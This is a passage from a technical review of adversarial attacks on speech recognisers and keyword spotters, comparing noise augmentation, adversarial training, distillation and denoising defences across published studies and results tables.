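An attack that stops too early can make a recogniser look robust. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, a set of results from a software testbed for attacks and defences, lists Qin and colleagues' targeted attack on an undefended DeepSpeech 2 at three step limits. The WER was evidently measured against the attacker's phrase, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. It was 63% with 100 steps, 20% with 200 and 11% with 400. A test with a fixed number of steps may therefore count an attack as failed when a training method has only slowed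 it down.

*Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation* (2021) also found, in the related task of speech emotion recognition, that noise augmentation can produce a false improvement in adversarial tests.

### Why did speed changes help wav2vec?

On wav2vec, training with speed changes alone lowered segmental SNR under attack by 4.5 dB, more than any other augmentation did on any recogniser. The perturbation's peak nearly doubled, and the attack first succeeded after 343 steps instead of 155. When Pizzi and colleagues added background noise and echo to the speed changes, the gain disappeared.

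This is odd because the fully augmented model also trained on speed changes. If learning to handle them meant that larger changes to the input were needed to cause an error, the fully augmented model should have kept some of the benefit. Training on speed changes also did little to improve wav2vec's accuracy in ordinary noise. With it, wav2vec transcribed 83.0% of noisy recordings without a mistake, against 81.3% without augmentation, a difference of five recordings out of 300.

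Chance in training is one possible explanation. A neural network's weights depend on random choices such as the order of the training data, and the paper reports only one model for each combination of recogniser and augmentation. Pizzi and colleagues checked for differences between the training methods with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions of results. The test accounts for variation among the 300 recordings, but not for variation between training runs with the same settings. Training each model several times would show how much of the 4.5 dB is due to chance and give a better idea of how far to trust the 3.4 dB on seq2seq 2.

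Alternatively, speed changes may have made the gradients less useful to this attack without removing the errors it was designed to search for. The doubling in the number of steps fits this explanation. A different kind of attack could have tested it.

### Does the benefit hold across all four recognisers?

In tests by Pizzi and colleagues, attacks on the two seq2seq models needed louder perturbations after noise augmentation, and one of those models also resisted more attacks. The Transformer improved slightly, and only in the loudness required, while wav2vec barely changed on any measure. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that noise augmentation improved robustness "across the board".

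They also conclude that speed changes helped less than the full combination, but on wav2vec and the Transformer, speed changes raised the loudness an attack needed more than the full combination did. On seq2seq 1, they slightly reduced the number of successful attacks, but the model was easier to attack by the other measures: the first successes came earlier and the perturbations were marginally quieter.

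The paper suggests that the gains may come from having more, and more varied, training data, but it didn't test this, for example by training the unaugmented models on the same amount of extra clean speech. Its observation that augmentation never made a model much easier to attack is better supported. Engineers who use augmentation to handle everyday noise have little reason to worry that it will make these recognisers much more vulnerable.

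The recognisers that gained most in ordinary noise also gained most under attack. Full augmentation cut the WER in noise by 8.0 points on seq2seq 1 and 6.7 on seq2seq 2, but by only 1.1 on the Transformer and 0.3 on wav2vec. Pizzi and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to pretraining, which had already exposed wav2vec to noisy speech. Four recognisers are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theory that increasing the distance between an input and the nearest one the model gets wrong helps against both noise and attacks.

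Performance in noise is nevertheless a poor guide to which of two recognisers is harder to attack. Without augmentation, wav2vec made about a quarter as many errors in noise as seq2seq 1, yet every attack on it succeeded, with a perturbation 9 dB quieter than on seq2seq 1. seq2seq 1 and the Transformer had almost the same WER in noise, but the perturbation could be almost 20 dB quieter on the Transformer.

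### Random and chosen noise of the same size

Żelasko and colleagues (2021) made a more direct comparison by testing random noise and FGSM perturbations with the same average power. They trained DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer from the Espresso speech toolkit on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech, with and without Gaussian noise. They then attacked each version on 100 clean test recordings.

The table gives WER against the spoken words, except in the last column:

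| Recogniser and training | Clean | Gaussian noise, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.01 | PGD, 0.0001 | PGD, 0.01 | Targeted attack | Targeted attack, against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, plain | 10.9% | 20.9% | 77.9% | 15.2% | 97.5% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise | 13.2% | 14.7% | 69.5% | 22.4% | 87.5% | 97.2% | 82.6% |
| Transformer, plain | 4.4% | 11.9% | 65.3% | 4.7% | 22.6% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
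| Transformer, noise | 5.6% | 5.6% | 25.4% | 5.5% | 18.1% | 99.7% | 12.6% |

On the plain Transformer, random noise added 7.5 points to the clean WER, while FGSM perturbations of the same power added 60.9. After noise training, random noise added nothing and FGSM added 19.8 points, about a third as much as before.

DeepSpeech 2 benefited much less under attack. Noise training reduced the damage caused by random noise from 10.0 points to 1.5, but reduced the damage caused by FGSM only from 67.0 to 56.3. The two recognisers were trained on the same data with the same kind of noise, so the difference must come from their design or the way they learned.

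Training with noise also raised the WER on clean speech, by 27% in relative terms on the Transformer and 21% on DeepSpeech 2 (the paper's text gives 15% for the latter). The training noise was up to thirty times as strong as the noise in the table. A noise range closer to the attack budget might have reduced clean accuracy less, but Żelasko and colleagues didn't try one.

The Transformer's improvement under PGD, from 22.6% to 18.1%, is weak evidence about its robustness, because label smoothing made PGD a poor attack on this recogniser. Żelasko and colleagues didn't test noise training without label smoothing, so the effect of noise training against an effective PGD attack is unknown.

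Their FGSM and PGD attacks also pushed the recogniser towards a random phrase of similar length instead of directly away from the spoken words. The attacks never came close to producing that phrase, though they caused many errors. Perturbations computed to raise the loss on the correct transcript might have caused more.

### When noise training made a weak attack worse

The weakest PGD attack harmed DeepSpeech 2 more when the model had been trained with noise. Its budget was 0.0001, about three times the smallest step in 16-bit audio. The attack raised the WER by 4.3 points on the plain version, from 10.9% to 15.2%, and by 9.2 points on the noise-trained one, from 13.2% to 22.4%. FGSM with the same budget gave almost the same result.

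At ten times that budget, noise training helped again, lowering the WER under PGD from 46.4% to 30.1%. The noise-trained recogniser's WER rose 9.2 points under the smallest perturbation but only another 7.7 when the perturbation grew tenfold. Żelasko and colleagues do not explain this pattern. The Transformer showed no similar pattern, so it may not be a general effect of noise training.

No defence in the study worked against perturbations of 0.1 or more. Under FGSM at 0.1, noise training raised the Transformer's WER from 108.0% to 122.8%, but this difference hardly matters because the transcripts are useless at either error rate. Perturbations of this size are also loud. If a recording has an average power of 0.01, they have about the same power as the speech.

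### Did the targeted attack on DeepSpeech 2 really fail?

Under Qin and colleagues' targeted attack, noise training raised the WER against the attacker's phrase from 5.1% to 82.6% on DeepSpeech 2 but only from 4.0% to 12.6% on the Transformer. Most of the attacker's phrase disappeared from DeepSpeech 2's transcripts, but their WER against the spoken words was still 97.2%.

The two attacks also started with different caps on the perturbation. The cap on DeepSpeech 2 was 0.01, and the perturbation could only become quieter from there. The cap on the Transformer was 0.75, close to the loudest signal that digital audio can hold. Żelasko and colleagues chose these settings so that the attack would work on each undefended recogniser. If noise training doubled the perturbation needed on DeepSpeech 2 from, say, 0.006 to 0.012, the attack would fail under the 0.01 cap, but an attacker could succeed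 by raising the cap.

The attack on DeepSpeech 2 also ran for at most 100 steps in its main stage. Armory's results suggest that this can be too few for the same attack even without a defence, although Armory's other settings may have differed. The 82.6% could therefore mean that the attack needed slightly louder perturbations, more steps or both. Running it again with a higher loudness cap and several thousand steps would show whether the recogniser is robust or whether those limits held the attack back.

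The Transformer still output most of the attacker's phrase after noise training when the attacker could make the perturbation almost as loud as needed. Żelasko and colleagues don't report how loud the final perturbations were, so noise training may have forced the attacker to use a louder one there too.

### Adding noise again at recognition time

Żelasko and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the recordings just before recognition to try to mask the perturbation. They ran the recogniser once on each noisy recording, whereas some later defences vote over several noisy copies. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 had little effect, while 0.1 raised the WER to at least 70%, so they chose 0.01.

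| Recogniser | Noise used in | Clean | FGSM, 0.01 | PGD, 0.01 | Targeted attack, against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | Neither | 10.9% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 5.1% |
| | Recognition | 20.9% | 80.6% | 90.6% | 80.1% |
| | Training | 13.2% | 69.5% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| | Both | 14.7% | 69.1% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Transformer | Neither | 4.4% | 65.3% | 22.6% | 4.0% |
| | Recognition | 11.9% | 40.3% | 33.3% | 24.7% |
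| | Training | 5.6% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 12.6% |
| | Both | 5.6% | 16.4% | 15.9% | 26.4% |

Adding noise at recognition makes a recogniser much less accurate if it hasn't trained on noise. On the plain Transformer, it nearly tripled the clean WER and worsened the result under PGD. After noise training, the same noise didn't raise the clean WER, and it lowered the WER under FGSM from 25.4% to 16.4%. On DeepSpeech 2, combining the two was little better than noise training alone.

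Against the targeted attack on DeepSpeech 2, adding noise once at recognition disrupted the attacker's phrase about as much as noise training did. On the Transformer, it disrupted the phrase more than noise training did. Neither method recovered the users' words, as the WER against what they said was between 97% and 103% in all these cases.

Noise training helped more when combined with the vocoder, the network that rebuilds the speech before recognition. Under the targeted attack, the Transformer's WER against the spoken words was 37.4% with the vocoder alone and 15.8% when noise training was added. The clean WER was about 5% in both cases. Noise training apparently helps the recogniser handle the part of the perturbation that the vocoder leaves.

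The Transformer's 15.8% was measured against an attacker without access to the vocoder. Żelasko and colleagues used only the smaller DeepSpeech 2 to test an attacker with access, and that attacker undid almost all the benefit for users.

### Attackers without the weights

The 2025 revision of Pizzi and colleagues' study, published in *Computer Speech and Language*, adds two black-box attacks. The first, from Alzantot and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm that tries many perturbed copies of a recording, keeps the most damaging and combines them into new ones. The second, Kenansville, removes weak components of the speech, a change listeners barely notice.

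The published audio samples include two recordings for each attack. Under the genetic attack, full augmentation cut the WER from 57% to 29% on one recording and from 58% to 33% on the other, with equally loud perturbations. Under the Kenansville attack, the WER fell from 42% to 17% and from 20% to 10%. The first Kenansville comparison is unfair because the perturbation was 8 dB quieter for the augmented model. In the second, the augmented model did better even though the perturbation was almost 10 dB louder.

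Four recordings selected for a demonstration can't establish an average effect, but the direction is plausible. These attacks don't use the model's gradients, so their disturbances are closer to the random corruption that noise augmentation prepares a recogniser for. Kenansville is also a fairly mild attack. In Armory's results for an undefended DeepSpeech 2, it raised the WER from 10% to 27% at an SNR of 20 dB, while PGD raised it to 46%. At 30 dB, Kenansville had almost no effect.

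The 3 dB gain on the seq2seq models doesn't carry over to attacks like Kenansville, because it measures how loud an added signal has to be. Nor does it carry over to newer attacks that rebuild the speech, such as the feature-and-vocoder method proposed in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

An attacker without the weights may also struggle to force a chosen phrase on a recogniser that has no defence at all. Żelasko and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on each of their two plain recognisers and tested them on the other. The attack failed to produce the chosen phrase in both directions, with a WER of about 100% against that phrase. The perturbations still damaged the transcripts, and WER against the spoken words reached 81.2% on DeepSpeech 2 and 17.9% on the Transformer. The perturbations tested on DeepSpeech 2 started with a much higher loudness cap,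 which may explain most of that difference.

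## How much does adversarial training protect a keyword spotter under attack?

Adversarial training protects a keyword spotter well against perturbations no larger than those used in training. In the main test, from 2023, it raised a small network's accuracy under attack from 3% to 80% and lowered its accuracy on clean clips by less than two percentage points. But the evidence comes mostly from one paper, one dataset and one perturbation budget. The earlier keyword studies that López-Espejo and colleagues review used adversarial examples to reduce ordinary false alarms and misses, not to resist attacks.

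### Four keyword models under AutoAttack

Guimarães and colleagues trained four models on Speech Commands, once in the ordinary way and once with TRADES, which penalises a model for changing its output under a perturbation. XVector and TC-ResNet have fewer than 100,000 weights each and would fit on a cheap device. Wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM are large networks pretrained on unlabelled speech, and they need at least two thousand times as much computation per clip. The attacks changed each audio sample by at most 0.0015. These are the accuracies on the twelve standard classes:

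| Model | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | TRADES, clean | TRADES, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XVector | 96.43% | 3.09% | 94.70% | 80.33% |
| TC-ResNet | 94.95% | 2.67% | 93.69% | 79.25% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 99.07% | 9.40% | 97.58% | 93.80% |
| WavLM | 98.94% | 6.48% | 97.95% | 94.79% |

Under attack, three of the four ordinary models scored below the 8.3% expected from random guessing among twelve classes, because the attack steers the model away from the correct class. Pretraining and larger model size hardly helped until the researchers added TRADES. For comparison, the unadapted keyword model in *AdaKWS*, a different network, kept 71% accuracy in Gaussian noise of strength 0.01, nearly seven times the attack budget.

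The results were similar with all 35 words in the dataset. TRADES raised TC-ResNet's accuracy under attack from 0.09% to 77.30% and WavLM's from 0.64% to 93.26%.

Under attack, the TRADES-trained XVector mislabelled 15% of the clips it had labelled correctly when clean. For WavLM, the figure was 3%. These figures count any error, so an attacker who needs a particular command would succeed less often.

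However, an attacker with the model's weights can test perturbations in private and use only one that works. If each recording of a word gave an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker with ten recordings would have an 80% chance of fooling the model at least once. Robust accuracy of 80% is therefore a large improvement for a user whose clips are attacked at random, but a weaker defence against an attacker who can choose the clip.

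### How demanding was the attack?

AutoAttack is a much better test than a single run of FGSM or PGD, but Guimarães and colleagues used only three of its four attacks, FAB and two versions of PGD. They left out Square Attack, the only one that doesn't use gradients, so their test is less likely to detect gradient masking, in which a model resists attacks only because its gradients aren't useful to the attacker. The large gains under three different attacks make complete gradient masking unlikely, but the true robust accuracy could be lower than the table shows.

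*Indicators of Attack Failure* describes another check: running the attack with no limit on the perturbation. Accuracy should then fall to zero, because the attacker could replace the whole recording with a different word. If it doesn't, the attack is getting stuck and its results at small budgets are unreliable. Guimarães and colleagues report only one budget, so their results don't include this check or show how quickly protection fades above 0.0015.

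Adversarial training can protect against attacks that weren't used in training, if they stay within the same perturbation budget. The TRADES models trained on perturbations from a PGD loop, yet they also held up against FAB, which searches for small perturbations in a different way. In *SpotOn*, which proposes a defence for voice-controlled devices, Jabbeen, Kumar and Sen argue that adversarial training is limited because engineers would have to generate examples from every possible attack. That is too pessimistic about attacks within one budget, but the objection is stronger for attacks that change the audio in ways the budget doesn't cover.

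*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) introduced the Kenansville attack, which removes weak components of the speech instead of adding a signal. The researchers adversarially trained six keyword models and found them less sensitive to the attack than the baseline, but also less accurate. They call the experiment preliminary and warn against treating it as strong evidence of a defence.

Choosing a different network can also help, but it doesn't replace adversarial training. Jabbeen and colleagues tested eight keyword models without adversarial training, using the black-box genetic attack from Alzantot and colleagues. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 17% on seven of them, but only to 58% on the eighth, a transformer. Under a white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, the transformer's accuracy was 17% according to the paper's text and 10% according to a table.

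Rebuilding the audio from a mel spectrogram, which discards some detail, raised the transformer's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack to 91%. But Jabbeen and colleagues apparently computed the perturbations without this step, so an adaptive attack that accounts for it might succeed far more often.

### How loud is a budget of 0.0015?

If audio samples range from −1 to 1 and the speech has a root-mean-square level of 0.05, a perturbation that uses the whole budget has an SNR of

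$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.05}{0.0015} \approx 30\text{ dB}$$

Guimarães and colleagues don't state the range of their samples, so this conversion rests on the inference that they run from −1 to 1. The most likely alternative, 16-bit integers, would make little sense because rounding would erase a change of 0.0015. On the ±1 scale, that change is about 49 integer steps. Some software for wav2vec 2.0 rescales every recording to a root-mean-square level of 1, and a budget applied after that step would give a much quieter perturbation, at about 56 dB.

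The same cap also gives different SNRs for different recordings. A full-budget perturbation is at 16 dB if the speech has a level of 0.01 and at 36 dB if the level is 0.1. A robust accuracy averaged over the dataset therefore combines perturbations that are easy to hear with ones that are much harder to notice.

Even at 30 dB, a perturbation may still be audible. In *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021) attacked a wake-word detector, the kind of keyword spotter that activates a voice assistant, with a single noise designed to work on many recordings. At 25 dB, the speech stayed clear, but listeners could still hear a hiss like an "s" or "f". A full-budget perturbation at 30 dB is only 5 dB quieter, though it could sound different because the attacker tailors it to one clip.

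A cap on loudness matters only if someone might notice the attack. An attacker playing audio to a device in an empty room could use a louder perturbation, and the results at 0.0015 are little evidence of how an adversarially trained model would respond to it. However, Guimarães and colleagues fed the perturbed audio directly into the model. An attack through a loudspeaker is harder because the perturbation must still work after passing through the room and the microphone.

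### What protection costs on clean clips

TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points in the twelve-class test. These losses are small compared with the gains under attack but large compared with the original error rates. On clean clips, XVector's error rate rose from 3.6% to 5.3%, WavLM's from 1.06% to 2.05%, and wav2vec 2.0's from 0.93% to 2.42%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. If a share $p$ of clips is attacked and every error matters equally, TRADES gives XVector a higher overall accuracy when

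$$(80.33 - 3.09)\,p > (96.43 - 94.70)(1-p)$$

This holds when $p$ is above about 2.2%, or one clip in 46. Most users probably face attacks far less often, so they would see more errors overall. A smart lock might still need the protection, because one forged command to open the door could do more harm than many missed commands.

Accuracy on isolated clips also doesn't show how a detector trades false alarms against missed words. Kavalerov and colleagues measured this for another defence, based on features modelled on the brain's auditory cortex. At one false alarm an hour, the detector missed 5% of wake words with or without the defence. At a stricter setting of one false alarm every ten hours, it missed 10% with the defence and 7% without. A keyword spotter trained with TRADES could also miss more words at a strict setting, but Guimarães and colleagues didn't test one on continuous audio.

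### Making a small model robust with a large teacher

The large models were more accurate and more robust than the small ones, so it would be useful to transfer their abilities to a network that fits on a device. Engineers often do this with knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to match the output of a large teacher. Guimarães and colleagues found that ordinary distillation transferred accuracy but not robustness.

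They compared ordinary distillation with two adversarial versions and their own method, VIC-KD. Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) teaches the student to match the teacher's output even when the student's input is perturbed. Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD) also replaces the single correct label with the probabilities the teacher assigns to all the classes. These are the results for an XVector student with a WavLM teacher:

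| Distillation method | Ordinary teacher: clean | Ordinary teacher: attacked | TRADES teacher: clean | TRADES teacher: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.91% | 8.00% | 96.62% | 7.19% |
| ARD | 95.27% | 78.33% | 95.29% | 74.03% |
| RSLAD | 95.34% | 81.30% | 95.69% | 81.90% |
| VIC-KD | 95.92% | 86.08% | 96.39% | 86.31% |

The TRADES-trained teacher correctly classified 94.79% of attacked clips, but the student trained from it by ordinary distillation got only 7.19% right. Across all four teacher-student pairs, the student's accuracy under attack stayed below 10% after ordinary distillation, and it was slightly lower with a robust teacher than with an ordinary one. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs on the training recordings, which it can do without matching them when an attacker slightly changes those recordings.

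VIC-KD gives the student both adversarial examples and information about the teacher's internal representation. For each clip, training works as follows:

1. The program makes two different random versions of the clip, for example one with background noise and one with an echo.
2. The teacher processes one version. The program combines the values from its layers and aggregates them over time into a single vector, $Z$.
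3. The program finds an adversarial perturbation in ten steps, adds it to the other version and gives the result to the student.
4. The student predicts the word. A small additional network converts the student's internal values into a vector $Z'$ of the same length as $Z$.
5. The program updates the student to recognise the word reliably and to bring $Z'$ closer to $Z$.

The loss is a weighted average of the TRADES loss and three terms for the vectors, where $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1:

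$$L = \lambda L_{\text{TRADES}} + (1-\lambda)\big[\mathrm{Inv}(Z,Z') + \mathrm{Var}(Z') + \mathrm{Cov}(Z')\big]$$

The invariance term, $\mathrm{Inv}$, is the mean squared difference between the teacher's and the student's vectors. The variance term, $\mathrm{Var}$, stops the student from giving every clip nearly the same vector. The covariance term, $\mathrm{Cov}$, discourages the student from storing the same information in several parts of the vector, which would waste a small network's capacity. The device needs only the student and its classifier, so recognition takes no longer than with the other methods. Training takes four times as long as with RSLAD.

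VIC-KD also reduced the loss of accuracy on clean speech. With an ordinary wav2vec 2.0 teacher, XVector reached 96.50% on clean clips and 86.12% under attack, both higher than with TRADES alone. Its clean accuracy was slightly above the 96.43% from ordinary training. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher is a fairer comparison, and it gave 96.77%, so making the model robust still lowered clean accuracy by about a quarter of a point.

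Using a robust teacher made little difference to VIC-KD's accuracy under attack, which changed by less than one point in all four pairs, rising in two and falling in two. Engineers who don't already have a robust teacher therefore gain little from training one first.

The paper's headline gains of 12% over ARD and 8% over RSLAD are relative improvements for one pair, a WavLM teacher and a TC-ResNet student. With that pair, VIC-KD reached 83.30%, compared with 74.13% for ARD and 77.17% for RSLAD, so the differences are 9.2 and 6.1 percentage points.

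### Adding noise and echo to adversarial training

Guimarães and colleagues also tested how much the random versions of each clip, which they call multi-view inputs, contribute to robustness. The versions included clean audio, background noise, echo, noise with echo, missing stretches of audio and changes in speed. Because the student's version also had an adversarial perturbation added, this test is the main evidence on combining noise augmentation with adversarial training in keyword spotting.

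The test used WavLM as the teacher and TC-ResNet as the student. Multi-view inputs improved accuracy under attack for every distillation method. ARD and RSLAD beat a TC-ResNet trained with TRADES and no teacher, which reached 79.25%, only with multi-view inputs. VIC-KD beat that baseline even without them.

The main results apparently include multi-view inputs for VIC-KD but not for ARD or RSLAD, since both score below 79.25% there for this pair. If so, multi-view inputs raised ARD by at least 2.4 percentage points and RSLAD by at least 1.3, whichever teacher the test used. Part of VIC-KD's advantage in the main results would then come from these inputs rather than its new loss.

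It is even harder to tell what caused VIC-KD's improvement over TRADES without a teacher. VIC-KD had a teacher and more varied audio, and the distilled models trained for 250 epochs while the baselines trained for 100. Training TRADES without a teacher for 250 epochs on the same varied audio would show how much the teacher adds.

The multi-view test doesn't show which change to the audio helped, because it combined noise, echo, speed changes and missing stretches, and also gave the student and teacher different versions of the same clip. Guimarães and colleagues suggest that this difference teaches the student to ignore irrelevant changes, but they say more research is needed.

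The test also doesn't show how well noise augmentation alone would work under attack, because it included no model trained on the same varied audio with neither a teacher nor adversarial perturbations. The results support adding noise and echo when the aim is to resist attacks, but they don't establish that the resulting model works better in everyday noise, because the researchers didn't test the finished models in those conditions.

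### A one-step method at a quieter level

*Adversarial Robustness in Speech Commands* (Hwang, 2023), an undergraduate thesis from the University of Illinois, found a large benefit from the less compute-intensive FGSM training. Hwang trained a keyword spotter on FGSM examples at an SNR of 40 dB and tested it at 45 dB. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 86.4% under FGSM and from 21.0% to 85.0% under PGD with 45 steps.

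The PGD result is encouraging because one-step training can produce a model that resists FGSM but fails against PGD, as Pal and colleagues found in speaker recognition. In Hwang's test, accuracy under the two attacks differed by just 1.4 percentage points after training, so the model had learned to resist more than the one-step attack.

But the test was fairly easy in another respect. At 45 dB, the perturbation's amplitude is 56% of what it was in training and less than a fifth of what it would be at 30 dB. The loss can curve less over such a small range, so a single gradient step is more likely to find a damaging perturbation. FGSM training might therefore work at 45 dB and fail at the level that Guimarães and colleagues tested.

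PGD might also have lowered accuracy further with more steps, since Hwang reports that it became stronger as steps increased, up to the 45 in the main result. Running it until the loss stopped rising would show whether 85.0% was close to the true robust accuracy. Hwang's result would also be too high if the attack code had a fault that *Indicators of Attack Failure* found in four widely used libraries, where PGD returned its last attempt even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

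The reported accuracy drops before adversarial training are also inconsistent. Hwang gives a 29.1% drop to 64.4% under FGSM, which implies a starting accuracy of 93.5%, and a 62% drop to 21.0% under PGD, which implies 83.0%. Treating the drops as relative gives 90.8% and 55.3%, which is no more consistent. The thesis abstract gives no clean accuracy after training, so it is unclear whether, or how much, the training reduced accuracy on clean audio.

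### What newer studies add

No keyword-spotting study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test adversarial training with larger waveform budgets or adaptive attacks, or to compare it with noise augmentation alone under attack. In 2025, Baranger and Maison tested noise-trained command models in everyday noise but not under attack. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) tests its new attack on a Speech Commands transformer with 98.37% clean accuracy, but lists no adversarially trained model among its targets.

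The closest recent work, *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (Zaatiti, Hajri and colleagues, 2025), covers isolated letters rather than keywords. A small network sorts Arabic letters with different vowel marks into 112 classes, using 1,024 numbers that a fixed wav2vec 2.0 model computes from each recording. A PGD attack with a budget of 0.05 cut the network's accuracy from about 65% to 32%. After adversarial training, the drop was only about 9%.

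Zaatiti and colleagues expanded about 8,000 training recordings to 30,000 by adding Gaussian noise and changing the pitch, speed and timing. Their classifier without adversarial training learned from this augmented audio, which makes it close to a noise-augmentation arm, but the attack still halved its accuracy. They didn't test a classifier trained without the augmentation, so the augmentation's effect under attack is unknown.

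The attack also changed the 1,024 numbers directly rather than the sound. A real attacker would have to find audio that produces the same change, and such audio may not exist, so the budget of 0.05 can't be compared with 0.0015 on a waveform. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy more here, from 66% to 58.96%, although the abstract describes clean accuracy as preserved.

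## Does adversarial training work for full speech recognition and against unfamiliar attacks?

Adversarial training makes a speech recogniser harder to attack, but it protects whole sentences less well than single keywords. In tests from 2026, adversarially fine-tuned recognisers still had word error rates of 54% to 62% when the attacker knew their weights and added a perturbation with 1/500 of the speech's power. The protection can disappear when perturbations are much larger than those used in training. Adversarial training also did very little against an attack that rebuilds the speech instead of adding a signal to it.

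### What changes from a keyword to a sentence

A keyword spotter makes one decision per clip, while a recogniser makes at least one for every word. If each word of a ten-word sentence had an independent 95% chance of being transcribed correctly under attack, the whole sentence would be correct only 60% of the time. Training therefore has to lower a loss that covers the entire sequence, and a single perturbation can disturb all of it. Nafez and colleagues give this as one reason adversarial training has had limited success on recognisers.

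The length of the transcript isn't fixed either, so an attack can add words as well as change or remove them. Whisper predicts each piece of text partly from its earlier output. Nafez and colleagues found that an attack could make it repeat words in a loop or produce fluent text unrelated to the audio. In a Portuguese example, it transcribed a sentence about a late train as a subtitling credit and thanks for watching. wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, a multilingual recogniser from Meta, label each audio frame without using their earlier output, so their errors stayed local. Most were wrong, missing or broken-up words.

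Recognisers also differ in how they use knowledge of language. wav2vec 2.0 and DeepSpeech use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the frame-by-frame method described earlier, which benefits from a separate language model. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, list a CTC recogniser whose WER on newspaper sentences was 27.3% without linguistic information and 8.2% with a language model based on three-word sequences. Attention-based recognisers such as Whisper learn likely word sequences within the network itself. Hybrid recognisers score sounds with a network and use a separate pronunciation dictionary and language model. None of the studies below compares the same adversarially trained recogniser with and without a language model, so the language model's effect on robustness is unknown.

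A recogniser that transcribed every spoken word correctly would also prevent an attacker from making it output a different sentence. But a recogniser can block the attacker's sentence and still get the spoken words wrong, so word error rate should be measured against both the spoken words and the attacker's sentence.

### Fine-tuning a hybrid recogniser

Joshi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a hybrid recogniser on seven-step PGD perturbations with budgets of up to 0.02. They then attacked it on 100 LibriSpeech recordings, aiming for random phrases about as long as the spoken ones. The attacker knew the weights of every part of the system, including the denoiser in the versions that had one. All the defended versions also added weak Gaussian noise to the audio at recognition, so the fair baseline is the undefended recogniser with the same noise:

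| Version | Clean | 7 steps, 0.01 | 500 steps, 0.01 | 500 steps, 0.1 | Attacker's phrase, 500 steps, 0.01 | Attacker's phrase, 500 steps, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.53% | 63.63% | 97.81% | 100.59% | 40.71% | 16.47% |
| Noise at recognition only | 4.66% | 65.68% | 101.41% | 101.22% | 16.37% | 17.19% |
| Recogniser fine-tuned | 4.73% | 40.42% | 68.84% | 101.95% | 91.07% | 10.03% |
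| Recogniser and denoiser fine-tuned | 5.22% | 12.19% | 62.36% | 96.25% | 97.94% | 48.92% |
| Only the denoiser fine-tuned | 5.64% | 10.29% | 25.40% | 82.84% | 100.05% | 93.23% |

The last two columns give WER against the attacker's phrase, where higher is better for the defender. The other columns give WER against the spoken words.

At a budget of 0.01, fine-tuning the recogniser alone stopped the attacker from getting most of the chosen phrase transcribed and hardly changed the clean WER. Under attack, however, the WER against the users' own words was still 69%. If the speech has an average power of 0.01, this budget gives an SNR of 20 dB, so a listener could probably hear the perturbation. At a budget of 0.001, seven-step PGD raised the fine-tuned recogniser's WER only to 5.90%, compared with 10.48% with noise alone.

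The best version kept the recogniser's weights fixed and fine-tuned only the denoiser in front of it. Of the five versions, it had by far the lowest WER under the 500-step attack at 0.01. It also had the highest clean WER, although Joshi and colleagues had expected the fixed weights to prevent the recogniser from adapting too closely to adversarial examples at the expense of clean speech.

The seven-step results greatly understated the WER that a stronger attack could cause. With 500 steps instead of seven, the WER of the version with both parts fine-tuned rose from 12.19% to 62.36%. The 25.40% for the best version may also be too low. At a budget of 0.1, a single FGSM step raised that version's WER to 90.05%, while seven steps of PGD raised it only to 65.29%. More steps normally do more damage, as they did on the undefended recogniser, so the denoiser may be making the gradients less useful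 to PGD. The study didn't include a gradient-free attack, which could have tested this explanation.

### End-to-end recognisers in 2026

Nafez and colleagues tested newer models and a quieter attack. They fine-tuned four large public recognisers on about 30 hours of Common Voice speech in each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. For adversarial training, they used ten-step PGD perturbations at 22 dB. The test attacks used 50 steps at 27 dB and were designed to cause as many errors as possible rather than produce a chosen phrase.

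Most of the tests used transferred attacks, computed on the public model before fine-tuning. Across the twelve combinations of model and language, these attacks raised the average WER of ordinarily fine-tuned recognisers from 16.4% to 92.6%, and that of adversarially fine-tuned recognisers from 20.3% to 42.8%. The public models' clean WER averaged 24.5% before any fine-tuning, so adversarial fine-tuning improved clean WER by only about half as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

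For four of the combinations, the paper also gives results for an attacker with the fine-tuned recogniser's weights:

| Recogniser and language | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, transferred attack | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, transferred attack | Adversarial, white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Medium, Polish | 9.6% | 86.7% | 12.9% | 44.0% | 57.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0, Polish | 12.2% | 86.2% | 17.3% | 33.7% | 54.1% |
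| Whisper-Medium, Portuguese | 12.5% | 83.6% | 16.1% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese | 19.8% | 109.9% | 26.4% | 41.9% | 61.6% |

The adversarially fine-tuned recognisers had a WER 13 to 20 points higher under white-box attacks than under transferred attacks. The study reports no white-box result for the ordinary versions, but their WER should be at least as high as under the transferred attack. That would mean adversarial training lowered the white-box WER by 26 points or more. Even so, the fine-tuned recognisers' transcripts had more than half as many errors as words, which makes them of little use.

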